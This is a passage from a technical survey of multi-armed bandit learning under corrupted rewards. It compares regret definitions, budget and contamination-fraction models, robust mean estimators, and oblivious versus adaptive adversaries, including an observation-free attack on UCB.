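where B is 5/4 in the version that Masoudian and Seldin give. If the learner keeps pulling bad arms, the right-hand side is of order √T. As the probabilities of the bad arms fall, it gets much smaller. True regret is the sum of Δ(i)·E[w_t(i)] over rounds and bad arms, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

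$$R_{\text{obs}} \le \sqrt{G \, R_{\text{true}}}, \qquad G = B^2 (1 + \log T) \sum_{i \ne a^*} \frac{1}{\Delta(i)}.$$

The other inequality is the conversion above, R_true ≤ R_obs + 2C. Substituting it yields R_obs² ≤ G(R_obs + 2C), and solving this quadratic inequality gives

$$R_{\text{obs}} \le G + \sqrt{2GC}.$$

The argument is called self-bounding because observed regret appears on both sides. (Zimmert and Seldin's proof, and Ito's, write regret as (1 + λ)R − λR, apply one inequality to each part and then choose the best λ. The resulting order is the same.)

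For true regret, the conversion has to be applied once more, and this is where the term of order C returns: R_true is at most G + √(2GC) + 2C. The square root no longer matters, since √(2GC) is at most the average of G and 2C, and the whole bound is of order G + C. For the two ads with a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, log T/Δ is about 69. Leaving out constants, the bounds are:

| Corruption C | Observed regret, log T/Δ + √(C log T/Δ) | True regret, log T/Δ + C |
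|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 69 |
| 200 | 190 | 270 |
| 2,000 | 440 | 2,070 |
| 20,000 | 1,240 | 20,070 |

At C = 200,000, the formula for observed regret gives about 3,800, which is worse than the √(KT) ≈ 1,400 that Tsallis-INF guarantees for arbitrary rewards. In Masoudian and Seldin's refinement, the logarithm shrinks as C grows, and the corruption term at this value of C is √T, or 1,000. Their derivation covers both extremes of C and yields the guarantee for arbitrary rewards as the limit for large C. The derivation also applies to any other algorithm that satisfies an inequality of the same form, including an extension of Tsallis-INF to episodic MDPs.

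The proof requires only that observed regret is at least the gap-weighted number of bad pulls minus some constant, so true rewards need not come from fixed distributions. Zimmert and Seldin use this condition to define a class of environments. The class includes cases where all the means move together and only the gaps stay fixed, as when every ad gets fewer clicks at weekends. Such movements require no corruption term. But in one of the paper's simulated environments of this kind, two other algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling (which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data), have almost linear regret.

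### Why √C is the right order, and where it fails

Ito shows that the square root cannot be improved in the expert problem, where the learner sees the rewards of all N actions after each round. Hedge, the full-information counterpart of EXP3, has observed regret of order log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ) in this problem. Ito proves a lower bound of the same order as long as this expression is at most √(T log N).

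The adversary in the lower bound makes the gap smaller without removing it. If it made all the experts equally good, the learner could not identify the best one, but its choices would cost nothing in observed rewards. Instead, the adversary shrinks the gap from Δ to

$$\Delta' = \sqrt{\Delta \log N / C}$$

for C/Δ rounds. Each round costs less than Δ, so the budget suffices. Identifying the best of N experts with a gap of Δ' takes about log N/Δ'² rounds, which is exactly C/Δ. The learner therefore chooses badly for much of this period and loses about Δ' each time, for a total of order log N/Δ' = √(C log N/Δ). With 100 experts, a gap of 0.2 and a budget of 1,000, the adversary lowers the gap to about 0.03 for 5,000 rounds, and the observed regret is of order 150. To maximize true regret, it would hide the gap completely.

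For bandits, Ito's lower bound is of order K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), again capped at √(KT). It differs from the Tsallis-INF upper bound by a logarithmic factor in T, and Ito conjectures that the upper bound is tight.

Observed regret also shows a difference between algorithms that may not appear in true regret. Ito describes the square-root bound in the expert problem as the first theoretical evidence that Hedge is more robust than follow-the-leader, which picks the expert with the best record so far.

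Some settings do not allow a bound of order √C. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, study problems in which each action is a vector and its mean reward is a linear function of that vector, so one action's reward gives information about others. They construct a fixed, infinite set of actions in the plane, some with arbitrarily small gaps, for which no learner can guarantee observed regret of order log T + √C. When C is about √T, every learner has regret of order at least C^{2/3} on this example. Even with finitely many actions, the smallest gap, Δ_min, can matter more under corruption than without it. In some problems, other actions are so informative that the uncorrupted regret is only a constant times log T however small Δ_min is, but corruption can still force observed regret of order √(C/Δ_min), capped at √T.

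### Large regret in individual runs

Lykouris and colleagues show that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted data can have observed regret of order C. This lower bound concerns realized regret, so it does not contradict the √C bound.

Its proof uses two arms. An algorithm whose regret on uncorrupted data is at most a constant times log T/Δ pulls the worse arm only about log T/Δ² times on average. The proof divides a long stretch of the game into intervals, each ending at three times the round in which it began. There are about log T intervals, so in at least one, from round C to round 3C, the algorithm pulls the seemingly worse arm only a constant number of times on average. The adversary makes the better arm look worse by Δ until round C and then stops. With constant probability, the algorithm pulls the better arm too rarely in the next 2C rounds to detect the change.

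In such a run, the learner gains at most about ΔC in observed rewards during the first C rounds, because the arm it prefers displays higher rewards. It then loses about 2ΔC by round 3C. Its observed regret is therefore about ΔC, which is of order C when the gap is fixed. In a run where the learner switches right after round C, its observed regret is about −ΔC. If half the runs went each way, pseudo-regret would be zero, although the observed regret in every run would be far from zero. Lykouris and colleagues prefer high-probability bounds for this reason. Zimmert and Seldin explain that their result is consistent with the impossibility theorems of Auer and Chiang (2016) because it bounds only pseudo-regret.

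The lower bound also depends on the algorithm's regret without an adversary. Lykouris and colleagues extend it, in a slightly weaker form, to algorithms with regret up to log^{1+α} T/Δ for any α below 1. Gupta and colleagues note that an algorithm with somewhat higher regret on uncorrupted data might avoid the bound. For true regret, by contrast, the order-C lower bound from the previous section holds for every learner.

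### Which regret papers bound, and which one fits

Papers often write simply "regret" for all of these quantities. The main results discussed here bound the following:

| Source | Rewards counted | Form of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Observed | Realized regret with high probability, and pseudo-regret |
| Gupta and colleagues | True | Sum of the gaps, with high probability |
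| Zimmert and Seldin | Observed | Pseudo-regret |
| Masoudian and Seldin | Observed | Pseudo-regret |
| Ito | Observed | Pseudo-regret |
| Zhao and Tan | Observed | Pseudo-regret |

The multiplicative bound of 2018 and the additive bound of 2019 therefore concern different quantities. Comparing them is still fair, because converting either one adds at most 2C, and both already contain a larger corruption term. Comparing a √C bound with a bound of order KC, as Masoudian and Seldin do when they list earlier results, is less fair. Tsallis-INF improves the corruption term from KC to order √C on observed regret, but only from KC to C on true regret. Ito handles this comparison explicitly, noting that the bound of order log N/Δ + C by Amir and colleagues (2020) for the expert problem concerns true regret and is tight there.

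If a regret bound already grows at least as fast as C, the choice of definition does not change its order. For example, *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies a learner that recommends actions by watching what a person chooses, where C is the number of rounds in which the person chooses badly. Regret against the person's actual choices and regret against the best choices differ by about C. Since both are of order at least C in the worst case, the same bounds apply to both, up to constants.

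For fraud, observed regret is the wrong measure. If a competitor's bots click on the worse ad 10,000 times, showing them that ad lowers the learner's observed regret, although no customer was interested. Gupta and colleagues argue that in click fraud and fake reviews only the uncorrupted rounds should count. This is convincing when a bot creates the whole round, since there was no customer for the platform to lose. But if malicious software deletes the clicks of genuine visitors, true regret over all rounds is the better measure, because those visitors still saw an ad and the platform should want to show them a good one.

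Observed regret is appropriate when the change is real, as with the building work, because a service that sent diners elsewhere served them well. Ito makes the same distinction for expert forecasts. Observed regret applies if the forecast itself is corrupted, because anyone who follows it bears the consequences. True regret applies if only the learner's record of the forecast is corrupted.

### When the adversary reacts to the learner

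Even when observed rewards are the ones that matter, observed regret can be misleading against an adaptive adversary. The comparison adds up what the benchmark arm would have displayed in each round, given the learner's actual earlier choices. But the adversary might have acted differently if the learner had pulled the benchmark arm from the beginning. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the comparison as one in which the adversary reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly plays others. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further and finds no natural interpretation of standard regret against an adaptive adversary.

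To correct this, Arora and colleagues define policy regret. Let f_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the reward in round t after the learner has pulled arms a_1 to a_t. Policy regret is

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a, \ldots, a) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t),$$

whereas observed regret has f_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a) in the first sum. The two are equal if the adversary is oblivious.

In an example equivalent to one from Arora and colleagues, both arms give a reward of 1 in every round unless the learner pulls arm A first, in which case both give 0 from round 2 on. Observed regret is zero because the two arms always give the same reward. But a learner that starts with A half the time loses about T/2 on average compared with always pulling B. Any learner starts with one of the two arms at least half the time, and the adversary can punish that choice, so no algorithm can guarantee policy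 regret that grows more slowly than T. They also observe that an algorithm could achieve low standard regret without choosing good arms, by provoking the adversary into making every arm worthless.

The learner can do better if the adversary reacts only to the last m pulls. The learner can pull the same arm for a block of τ rounds and treat the average reward as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of a block depend on pulls from earlier blocks, so longer blocks reduce the adversary's influence but leave the learner with fewer observations. Balancing these effects gives policy regret of order T^{2/3} for ordinary bandits, compared with √T for standard regret.

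True regret avoids the problem because the true rewards have the same distributions whatever the learner has done. A corruption cap C that holds for every possible sequence of pulls also limits how much corruption can add to policy regret. The learner's observed total is at most C below its true total, and the benchmark's is at most C above, so policy regret exceeds true regret by at most 2C. However, the √C guarantee does not extend to policy regret. Suppose both arms have a true reward of 1 in every round, and the adversary uses a budget of 1,000 to set both rewards to 0 for 1,000 rounds if the learner's first pull is the arm it was more likely to choose. True regret and observed regret are both zero, but policy regret is at least 500.

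## A corrupted fraction of the data

A corruption budget C suits an attack that ends, but many errors continue throughout learning. If a sensor gives a false reading one time in a hundred, the total corruption grows in proportion to T, and so does any regret bound with a term of order C. For such errors, theorists limit the fraction ε of observations that are corrupted, often without limiting the size of each corruption.

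### Random errors and chosen errors

The standard model comes from robust statistics, where Peter Huber introduced it in 1964. When the learner pulls an arm whose true rewards have distribution P, it observes a draw from P with probability 1 − ε and a draw from some other distribution Q with probability ε. Its observations therefore follow the distribution

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q.$$

Q is arbitrary. It can differ between arms and produce values far outside the range of genuine rewards. The fraction ε must be below one half, because otherwise the false data could outweigh the true data.

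Papers differ in how freely Q can change. In *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022), each arm has a fixed Q, while in *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), Q can vary from round to round. In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021), an adversary picks each false value after seeing the learner's action and the whole history. In all three models, the rounds open to corruption are selected purely at random.

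Other models let the adversary choose which rounds to corrupt. *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) uses random corruption for ordinary bandits. For contextual bandits, according to Gupta and colleagues, it lets the adversary choose the rounds but limits corruption to at most a fraction ε of the first t rounds, for every t. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) applies the same limit to each arm separately, so with ε = 0.05 the adversary cannot corrupt an arm's rewards before that arm's 20th pull. This adversary knows all past and future true rewards, sees the learner's choice and can report any number as the reward.

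Applying the rule to each arm separately protects arms that the learner rarely pulls. If the learner pulls an arm once every 20 rounds, a limit on the corrupted fraction of all rounds can let the adversary corrupt every reward from that arm.

Random corruption does not obey a prefix rule exactly. With ε = 0.05, the probability that more than five of 100 pulls return false rewards is 38%. An estimator built for a fixed corrupted fraction therefore needs a margin, which *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) adds by inflating the fraction. The margin can be small when there are many observations. Out of 10,000, about 500 are false on average, and more than 600 are almost never false. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also modifies a standard estimator to allow for a random number of corrupted samples.

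An adversary can do more damage with the same ε if it chooses which rewards to corrupt after seeing them. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.05, the adversary can turn successes into failures in 5% of the better arm's pulls and failures into successes in 5% of the worse arm's pulls. Both arms then succeed half the time. If the corrupted pulls were chosen at random, nearly half of the replacements would have no effect because the reward already had the desired value.

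### Why one outlier ruins an average

Suppose an arm's first five true rewards are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which average 5, and corruption replaces the 3 with 1,003. The average rises to 205. A different false value could move the average anywhere, so a single corrupted observation can make any arm look best or worst.

The median, the middle value after sorting, only moves from 5 to 6. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the smallest and largest observations and averages the rest. If it drops one observation at each end, it is also 6. Huber's estimator is the number θ that solves

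$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_\beta(X_i - \theta) = 0,$$

where ψ_β(x) equals x when x lies between −β and β, and otherwise equals whichever of −β and β is nearer. Without this cap, the solution would be the ordinary average. With β = 2, the solution is again 6, because the five observations contribute −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. All three estimates are off by 1, and they would still be off by 1 if the false value were a million. A large β makes Huber's estimator behave like the average, and a small β makes it behave like the median.

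Some error remains however much data the learner collects. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, the worst Q for the median puts all the false values on one side. The median of the observations then lies a distance b from the true mean, where (1 − ε)Φ(b/σ) = 1/2 and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For ε = 0.05, b is 0.066σ. Agrawal and colleagues cite a classical result that, if the true distribution is symmetric with a single peak, no estimator that shifts along with the data has a smaller worst-case error than the median.

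The median is useless for clicks, since two ads with click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 both have a median of 1. Trimmed means and Huber's estimator can still compare them, but lopsided distributions raise the unavoidable error. If the learner knows only that the variance is at most σ², the trimmed mean in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* has an error of order

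$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/M}\right)$$

after M observations, except with probability δ. More data shrink only the second term. To see why √ε is necessary, compare an arm that always pays 0 with one that pays 4.6 one time in twenty. The second arm has a variance of about 1 and a mean of 0.23, close to √0.05. If 5% of the data may be false, the learner cannot tell whether the payments of 4.6 are real.

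Robust estimators also help with heavy-tailed rewards, where extreme values are genuine but rare, though they need different settings than for contaminated data. Basu and colleagues note that for heavy tails alone, β should grow like σ√n, so that the estimator eventually uses almost all the data without adjustment. Under contamination, β has to stay bounded because the false observations can shift the estimate by order βε. In their simulations, algorithms tuned for heavy tails had linear regret once the data were contaminated.

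Heavy tails slow learning but don't set a permanent limit, because regret can still grow more slowly than T. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), which treats heavy tails and corruption together, reports that the best known regret for heavy tails alone grows as T^{1/(1+κ)} when the noise has a finite moment of order 1 + κ, for κ between 0 and 1.

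### When two arms look the same

Contamination can make two arms impossible to tell apart, and no estimator can get around this. Let P₁ and P₂ be their true reward distributions. The adversary succeeds if it can find Q₁ and Q₂ with

$$(1-\varepsilon)P_1 + \varepsilon Q_1 = (1-\varepsilon)P_2 + \varepsilon Q_2.$$

Wherever P₂ assigns more probability than P₁, Q₁ has to make up the difference, and Q₂ has to do the same in the opposite case. The total shortfall on each side is (1 − ε)·TV(P₁, P₂), where the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Each Q can supply a total of ε, so the arms can look identical exactly when

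$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_2) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For arms that pay 0 or 1, the total variation distance equals the gap between the means, so corruption at ε = 0.05 can hide gaps up to about 0.053. For example, if the means are 0.526 and 0.474, and every false reward is 0 on the better arm and 1 on the worse one, both arms pay 1 about half the time. Basu and colleagues state the limit for such arms as Δ ≤ 2σε/√(1 − 2ε), which is the same condition when the two means are equally far from one half.

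An adversary that sees each reward and picks which ones to replace can shift each distribution by ε in total variation distance, so it can make two distributions up to 2ε apart look identical. The table compares the largest gap that each kind of contamination can hide.

| ε | 0/1 rewards, random corruption | 0/1 rewards, chosen corruption | Gaussian rewards, random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.025σ |
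| 5% | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.13σ |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.20 | 0.28σ |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.40 | 0.64σ |
| 40% | 0.667 | 0.80 | 1.93σ |

Below the limit, regret is linear. The argument is the same as in the lower bound for budgets, except that the adversary's budget never runs out. With means of 0.526 and 0.474, the learner loses about 26,000 clicks over a million rounds. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (Mukherjee, Tajer and colleagues, 2021) describes the arms' means as only partially identifiable. Its learner tries to find the best arm rather than to minimize regret, but faces the same limit.

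When the gap Δ is above the limit and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner doesn't need a robust estimator. Random contamination moves an arm's expected observed reward from μ to somewhere between (1 − ε)μ and (1 − ε)μ + ε. The best arm therefore still has the highest expected observed reward, by at least (1 − ε)Δ − ε, and the proof for ordinary arm elimination works with this smaller gap, even if Q changes in response to the learner's past choices.

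For the two ads with click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.14. The regret bound over a million rounds rises only from about 2,200 to 4,500 clicks, even though about 50,000 observations are false. The earlier attack defeated the same algorithm by controlling the first 222 rounds. That attack is not possible here, because on average only 11 of those rounds would produce false observations.

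### Logarithmic regret with unbounded errors

When false rewards can be arbitrarily large, the learner has to replace the average with a robust estimate of each arm's mean. HuberUCB, by Basu and colleagues, ranks arms by Huber's estimator plus a confidence width that includes the error left by contamination. The learner has to know ε and each arm's standard deviation σ, and it has to pull every arm on the order of log T times before it can trust the estimates.

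Basu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for true rewards with finite variance, as long as the gaps are large enough. For symmetric distributions, β = 4σ and ε below 0.1, the requirement is

$$\Delta\,(p-\varepsilon) > 32\,\sigma\varepsilon,$$

where p is the probability that a true reward lies within 2σ of its mean. With Gaussian rewards and ε = 0.01, the gap has to exceed 0.34σ, about 13 times the identification limit. For lopsided distributions, Huber's estimator has an extra error of up to 2σ²/β. The best choice of β then makes the required gap of order σ√ε, the same order as the unavoidable error above.

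One of the paper's simulations appears to do better than the limit allows. Its three arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.97 and 0.99, and HuberUCB's regret stays logarithmic at ε = 3% and 5%, although either level can hide the 0.02 gap between the best two arms. At 3%, the false rewards even make the second arm look better than the third, with observed success rates of about 0.971 and 0.960. HuberUCB probably succeeds because the experimenters set β for each arm to a tenth of its σ, which nearly determines the mean of an arm that pays 0 or 1.

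CRIMED closes the distance to the identification limit for Gaussian rewards with a known variance. The algorithm estimates each arm's mean by the median of its observations. Agrawal and colleagues first prove that any learner with good regret on every instance has to pull a worse arm at least about log T / kl times under the worst contamination. Here kl is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how quickly data distinguish two distributions) between a contaminated version of that arm and a contaminated version of an arm as good as the best one. CRIMED matches this bound as T grows, for any ε below one half, whenever every gap exceeds

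$$\Delta_{\min} = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

This gap is twice the worst-case error of the median, and at this gap the total variation distance between two Gaussian arms reaches ε/(1 − ε). kl is then zero and logarithmic regret is impossible.

Agrawal and colleagues tested CRIMED on Gaussian arms with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. One observation in a hundred was false, with values around 10 for the two worse arms and −20 for the best one. Over 10,000 rounds, a version without protection had linear regret. CRIMED and HuberUCB both had logarithmic regret, and CRIMED's was lower. The guarantee depends on the distributions being symmetric, because the median of a skewed distribution can be far from its mean even without corruption.

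Large gaps help less than usual under contamination. In an uncorrupted Gaussian bandit, a very bad arm soon gives itself away. With contamination, a few terrible rewards might all be false. For 0/1 arms with gaps above 2σ, Basu and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least about

$$\frac{\log T}{(1-2\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

pulls of each worse arm. This is only about five pulls for ε = 0.05 and a million rounds, but no increase in the gap reduces it.

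CRIMED requires an upper bound on ε that is below one half, but not the exact value of ε. If half an arm's rewards cluster around 0 and half around 5, either cluster could be the genuine one. Agrawal and colleagues use this symmetry to show that without such a bound, no learner can construct a useful confidence interval for an arm's true mean or guarantee logarithmic regret for every ε below one half. Arm elimination with rewards between 0 and 1 never uses ε, but this does not contradict their result, because the algorithm's guarantee requires a gap above ε/(1 − ε), which a learner that doesn't know ε cannot check.

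Niss and Tewari give guarantees against an adversary that chooses its targets. Their algorithm, crUCB, is a UCB algorithm that uses either a trimmed mean or the average of the shortest interval containing a fixed share of the data. Its true regret is of order √(KT log T) if ε is small enough. With the trimmed mean and true rewards between 0 and b, the condition is

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\Delta_{\min}}{4(\Delta_{\min} + 4b)},$$

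where Δ_min now means the smallest gap between the best arm and another. For the two ads, this allows 1.2% of the data to be false, whereas the adversary would need about 10% to hide the gap. Since no gap can exceed b, the condition never allows more than 5%.

All these results concern true regret. Observed regret has little meaning when corruption is unbounded, because one false reward of a billion would outweigh all the other rewards. Basu and colleagues add that the contaminated distribution may not have a finite mean.

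### Contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a list of features for every action before it chooses, and the features change from round to round. Chen and colleagues study the linear case, where an action's mean loss is a weighted sum of its features and the learner does not know the weights. Let R bound the size of the mean losses and σ the size of the noise. For random contamination with a known upper bound on ε below one half, Chen and colleagues prove that true regret is at most of order

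$$\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt{K\log(1/\varepsilon)}\;T,$$

plus terms that grow more slowly than T.

This regret is linear because the theorem does not assume a minimum gap. Depending on the features, the learner can repeatedly face actions too similar to distinguish, and for Gaussian noise the identification limit is about 2.5εσ when ε is small. Some regret of order εσT is therefore unavoidable. The theorem's achievement is keeping R out of the linear term. In Chen and colleagues' example of a robot arm, some actions require far more torque than others, although each outcome is fairly predictable. If R is 100 times σ, an error proportional to R could be 100 times as large as one proportional to σ.

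Huber's estimator is not enough for this because it minimizes a convex loss function. Chen and colleagues construct a regression problem in which every method that minimizes a convex loss has a squared error of at least order ε³Rσ. Their own algorithm alternates between an ordinary least-squares fit and a step that reweights the observations.

The random choice of corrupted rounds is essential here. Suppose the only feature is 1 in 1% of rounds and 0 in the rest, and the unknown weight is either R or −R. Only the rounds with a 1 reveal the sign. An adversary that can choose which 1% of rounds to corrupt can falsify every round with a 1, which leaves the learner with no information about the sign and a mean squared prediction error of order εR². If 1% of 100,000 rounds are instead corrupted at random, only about 10 of the roughly 1,000 informative rounds are affected. Letting the adversary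 choose the rounds can therefore make learning impossible when there are contexts, whereas for an ordinary arm it roughly doubles the gap that the adversary can hide.

### Converting between fractions and budgets

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a corrupted round uses at most one unit of C_max. Random contamination with ε = 1% over 100,000 rounds therefore corresponds to a budget of about 1,000. This holds even if the adversary sees which arm the learner chose before picking the false value, because the adversary could have prepared a value for each arm in advance. Algorithms for an unknown budget apply directly. For example, Tsallis-INF has true regret of order (log T)/Δ + 1,000.

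Converting the fraction to a budget discards the information that the errors are spread out. At ten million rounds the budget is 100,000, and the regret bound grows with it. But for a gap of 0.2, the bound for ordinary arm elimination under random contamination is only about 2,900. When the gap is close to the identification limit, the conversion does not change the order of magnitude of the bound, because regret of order εT is then unavoidable.

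A budget cannot safely be converted to a fraction. A budget of 1,000 is 1% of 100,000 rounds, but the adversary may use it all in the first 1,000 rounds and make every observation in them false. The 222-round attack on the two ads worked this way. A budget does imply a prefix rule after a delay. With C = 1,000 and 0/1 rewards, at most 5% of all rounds so far can be corrupted from round 20,000 onwards. This rule limits the corrupted share of all rounds together, so the share for a rarely pulled arm can still be much higher.

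The corrupted fraction, like a count of corrupted rounds, does not depend on the size of each error. A sensor that reads very slightly too high in every round uses little budget but corrupts 100% of the observations, so results for ε below one half do not cover it.

With unbounded rewards, no finite budget corresponds to a contamination fraction, because a single false value can exceed any budget. Budget models assume this does not happen. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, for instance, limits each corruption to 1 and also limits the total. If the learner knows that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can enforce such a limit itself by replacing observations above 1 with 1 and those below 0 with 0. It cannot do this for Gaussian rewards, because their true values have no fixed range.

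### Which errors fit which model

Random contamination suits faults that are unrelated to the learner. Basu and colleagues' main example is a beekeeper who compares treatments against parasitic mites by counting dead mites by hand. If the average count were 100, simple random variation would give a standard deviation of about 10, but the standard deviation in published counts is above 200. The researchers cannot say how much of this comes from miscounting and how much from genuine extremes, so they allow for both. They also treat hail and pest outbreaks as corruption. These do real damage to the crop, but it makes sense to leave that damage out of the regret if the choice of treatment did not affect it.

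Survey answers fit this model less neatly. Niss and Tewari want to use bandits to choose teaching materials from student ratings, and they cite estimates that 1% to 30% of survey responses are careless, most often 8% to 12%. At 10%, random corruption can hide a difference of 11 percentage points in how often students mark two explanations as helpful. Their condition for bounded rewards allows at most 5% corruption, which is below the typical range. The same research finds that careless respondents are generally not a random sample. If they arrive in groups or favor certain questions, a prefix rule for each arm is more realistic than independent coin flips, provided ε is large enough to cover the worst stretch.

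Click fraud can fit either a fraction model or a budget model. Some people click on random ads to hide their interests from advertisers, which produces a steady rate of false clicks that a fraction describes well. A competitor who rents bots for a day has limited resources but can choose the day, so the budget model of Lykouris and colleagues fits better.

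## Adversaries that plan ahead and adversaries that react

A competitor who rents bots for click fraud is an oblivious adversary if they write the bots' whole schedule in advance, and an adaptive adversary if they adjust it as they watch which ads the platform shows. The adaptive adversary therefore knows more when committing to a round's corruption.

| Information available for round t | Oblivious | Adaptive |
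|---|---|---|
| The learner's algorithm | Yes | Yes |
| True rewards up to and including round t | A fixed rule may use them | Yes |
| The learner's actions before round t | No | Yes |
| The learner's probabilities in round t | Only if it can predict them | Yes |

A rule such as "report 0 whatever the true reward was" counts as a plan made in advance, because it does not depend on anything the learner does. The last row follows from the others because the learner computes its probabilities from its past actions and observations. Anyone who knows the algorithm and that history can compute the same probabilities.

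The adaptive adversary of Lykouris and colleagues has everything listed in the right-hand column. The adversary that Liu and colleagues assume for SAMBA knows the history and the learner's policy, but it acts before the environment draws the rewards, so it cannot react to the current true reward. In linear bandits, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) describes an adaptive adversary that may know the policy and the past. None of these adversaries sees the current action before choosing its corruption, a question of timing that is separate from adaptivity.

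### Predicting a deterministic learner

If the learner does not randomize, the algorithm and the observed rewards determine its actions. Anyone who can predict those rewards can run the algorithm in advance to find the actions. This is easy during an attack because the adversary sets the rewards that the learner observes. In the 222-round attack on the two ads, arm elimination alternates between them, so an oblivious adversary who knows which ad comes first needs to fake only the reward that the platform will see in each round. This lowers C_max from about 186 to about 133, and the learner observes the same data.

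Once the attack ends, the observations are random again, and the round in which UCB next tries a neglected arm depends on them. An oblivious adversary can only guess that round, while an adaptive one can compute it from the rewards it sees. This advantage disappears if the oblivious adversary knows all the true rewards beforehand, because it can then simulate the whole game and plan the same corruptions an adaptive adversary would make.

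A deterministic algorithm can be robust to corruption, although Lykouris and colleagues argue that several refinements of UCB are not robust because their determinism lets the adversary corrupt the best arm whenever the learner is about to pull it. Arm elimination with intervals widened by C/n is also deterministic, and it tolerates any adversary within the cap because the C/n argument holds even if the adversary knows which arm the learner will pull next.

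Randomization hides each draw from an adaptive adversary only until the round ends, so the learner needs fresh randomness every round. Suppose the learner wants to pull an arm about once per 100 rounds and picks one round at random from each block of 100. In one block out of 100, on average, it has not pulled the arm by the end of round 99, so an adaptive adversary knows that it will do so in round 100. If the adversary corrupts only those rounds, every unit of corruption affects a pull of the arm. If the learner instead pulls the arm with probability 1/100 in every round, each unit has a 1% chance of affecting a pull, whatever the adversary has seen. An oblivious adversary has a 1% chance under either schedule.

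Even fresh randomness hides little when the learner pulls one arm with probability close to 1, except for the timing of the rare pulls of other arms. It hides nothing from an adversary who has the seed of the learner's random number generator, a case that Liu and colleagues explicitly rule out.

### An attack that never observes the learner

The attack by Jun and colleagues described earlier depends on seeing which arm the learner pulled. Without that information, an adversary would have to lower the rewards of all the other arms in every round, which means corrupting all T rounds. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, found a much cheaper way to steer a learner towards a target arm without watching it:

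1. For C₁ rounds, set every arm's reward to 0.
2. For C₂ rounds, set the target's reward to 1 and every other reward to 0.
3. Leave all remaining rounds alone.

The zeros make all the arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps pulling each of them and collects a lot of false evidence against the best one. Jun and colleagues' attack never changes the target arm's rewards, so the learner soon avoids the other arms and collects little false evidence about them.

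One of the simulations lasts 50,000 rounds and uses two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8, with the worse arm as the target. The attack on UCB consists of 34 rounds of zeros, then 66 rounds in which only the target gives a reward. In this version of UCB, an arm's index is its average reward plus √(log T / n). UCB pulls each arm 17 times during the zeros, which leaves the better arm with an average of 0 and an index of √(10.8/17), or about 0.798. The next 66 rounds raise the target's average to about 0.795. After that, its average stays close to 0.8, and the added term keeps its index above 0.798. The better arm's index can't change unless UCB pulls that arm, and UCB never does so again. The regret is about 5,000, the same as for pulling the worse arm in every round.

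The same calculation works for any target mean μ. The zeros have to push the other arms' indices below μ, which takes about log T / μ² pulls of each of those arms.

| Algorithm | Corrupted rounds (order of magnitude) | Corrupted rounds in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | K log T / μ² | 100 |
| Thompson sampling | K log T / μ² | 100 |
| ε-greedy with a fixed ε | εT/μ + K, ignoring logarithms | 300 |

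The middle column gives about how many rounds the learner then spends on arms other than the target, with high probability. Attacking ε-greedy takes more corruption because its random pulls keep producing genuine rewards from the better arm, and the zeros have to outweigh them.

Xu and colleagues also prove a broader result about algorithms that use only each arm's average reward and number of pulls, and favor arms with higher averages. If such an algorithm has sublinear regret on clean data, it has linear regret on some instance where the adversary corrupts a vanishing share of rounds. The result does not apply to EXP3, which does not base its choices on these averages.

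The schedule requires knowledge of the algorithm and of the target's mean. For an adversary that does not know the mean, Xu and colleagues propose estimating it during the first phase. As written, this version requires the adversary to observe the learner, because it must count how often the learner has pulled the target. The count is unnecessary, though, since their adversary sees every arm's true reward in every round and could estimate the mean from all of the target's rewards instead.

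An adversary can therefore do harm without reacting, but reacting can reduce the corruption it needs. Thompson sampling and ε-greedy behave differently from run to run, so a schedule fixed in advance has to be long enough for the runs that go badly for the adversary. An adversary that watches the learner can stop as soon as the better arm has collected enough zero rewards.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves a general equivalence between the two types of adversary for statistical problems in which the learner receives the whole sample at once. The result does not carry over directly to bandits, where the learner's actions determine which data it receives.

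### What adaptivity changes in a proof

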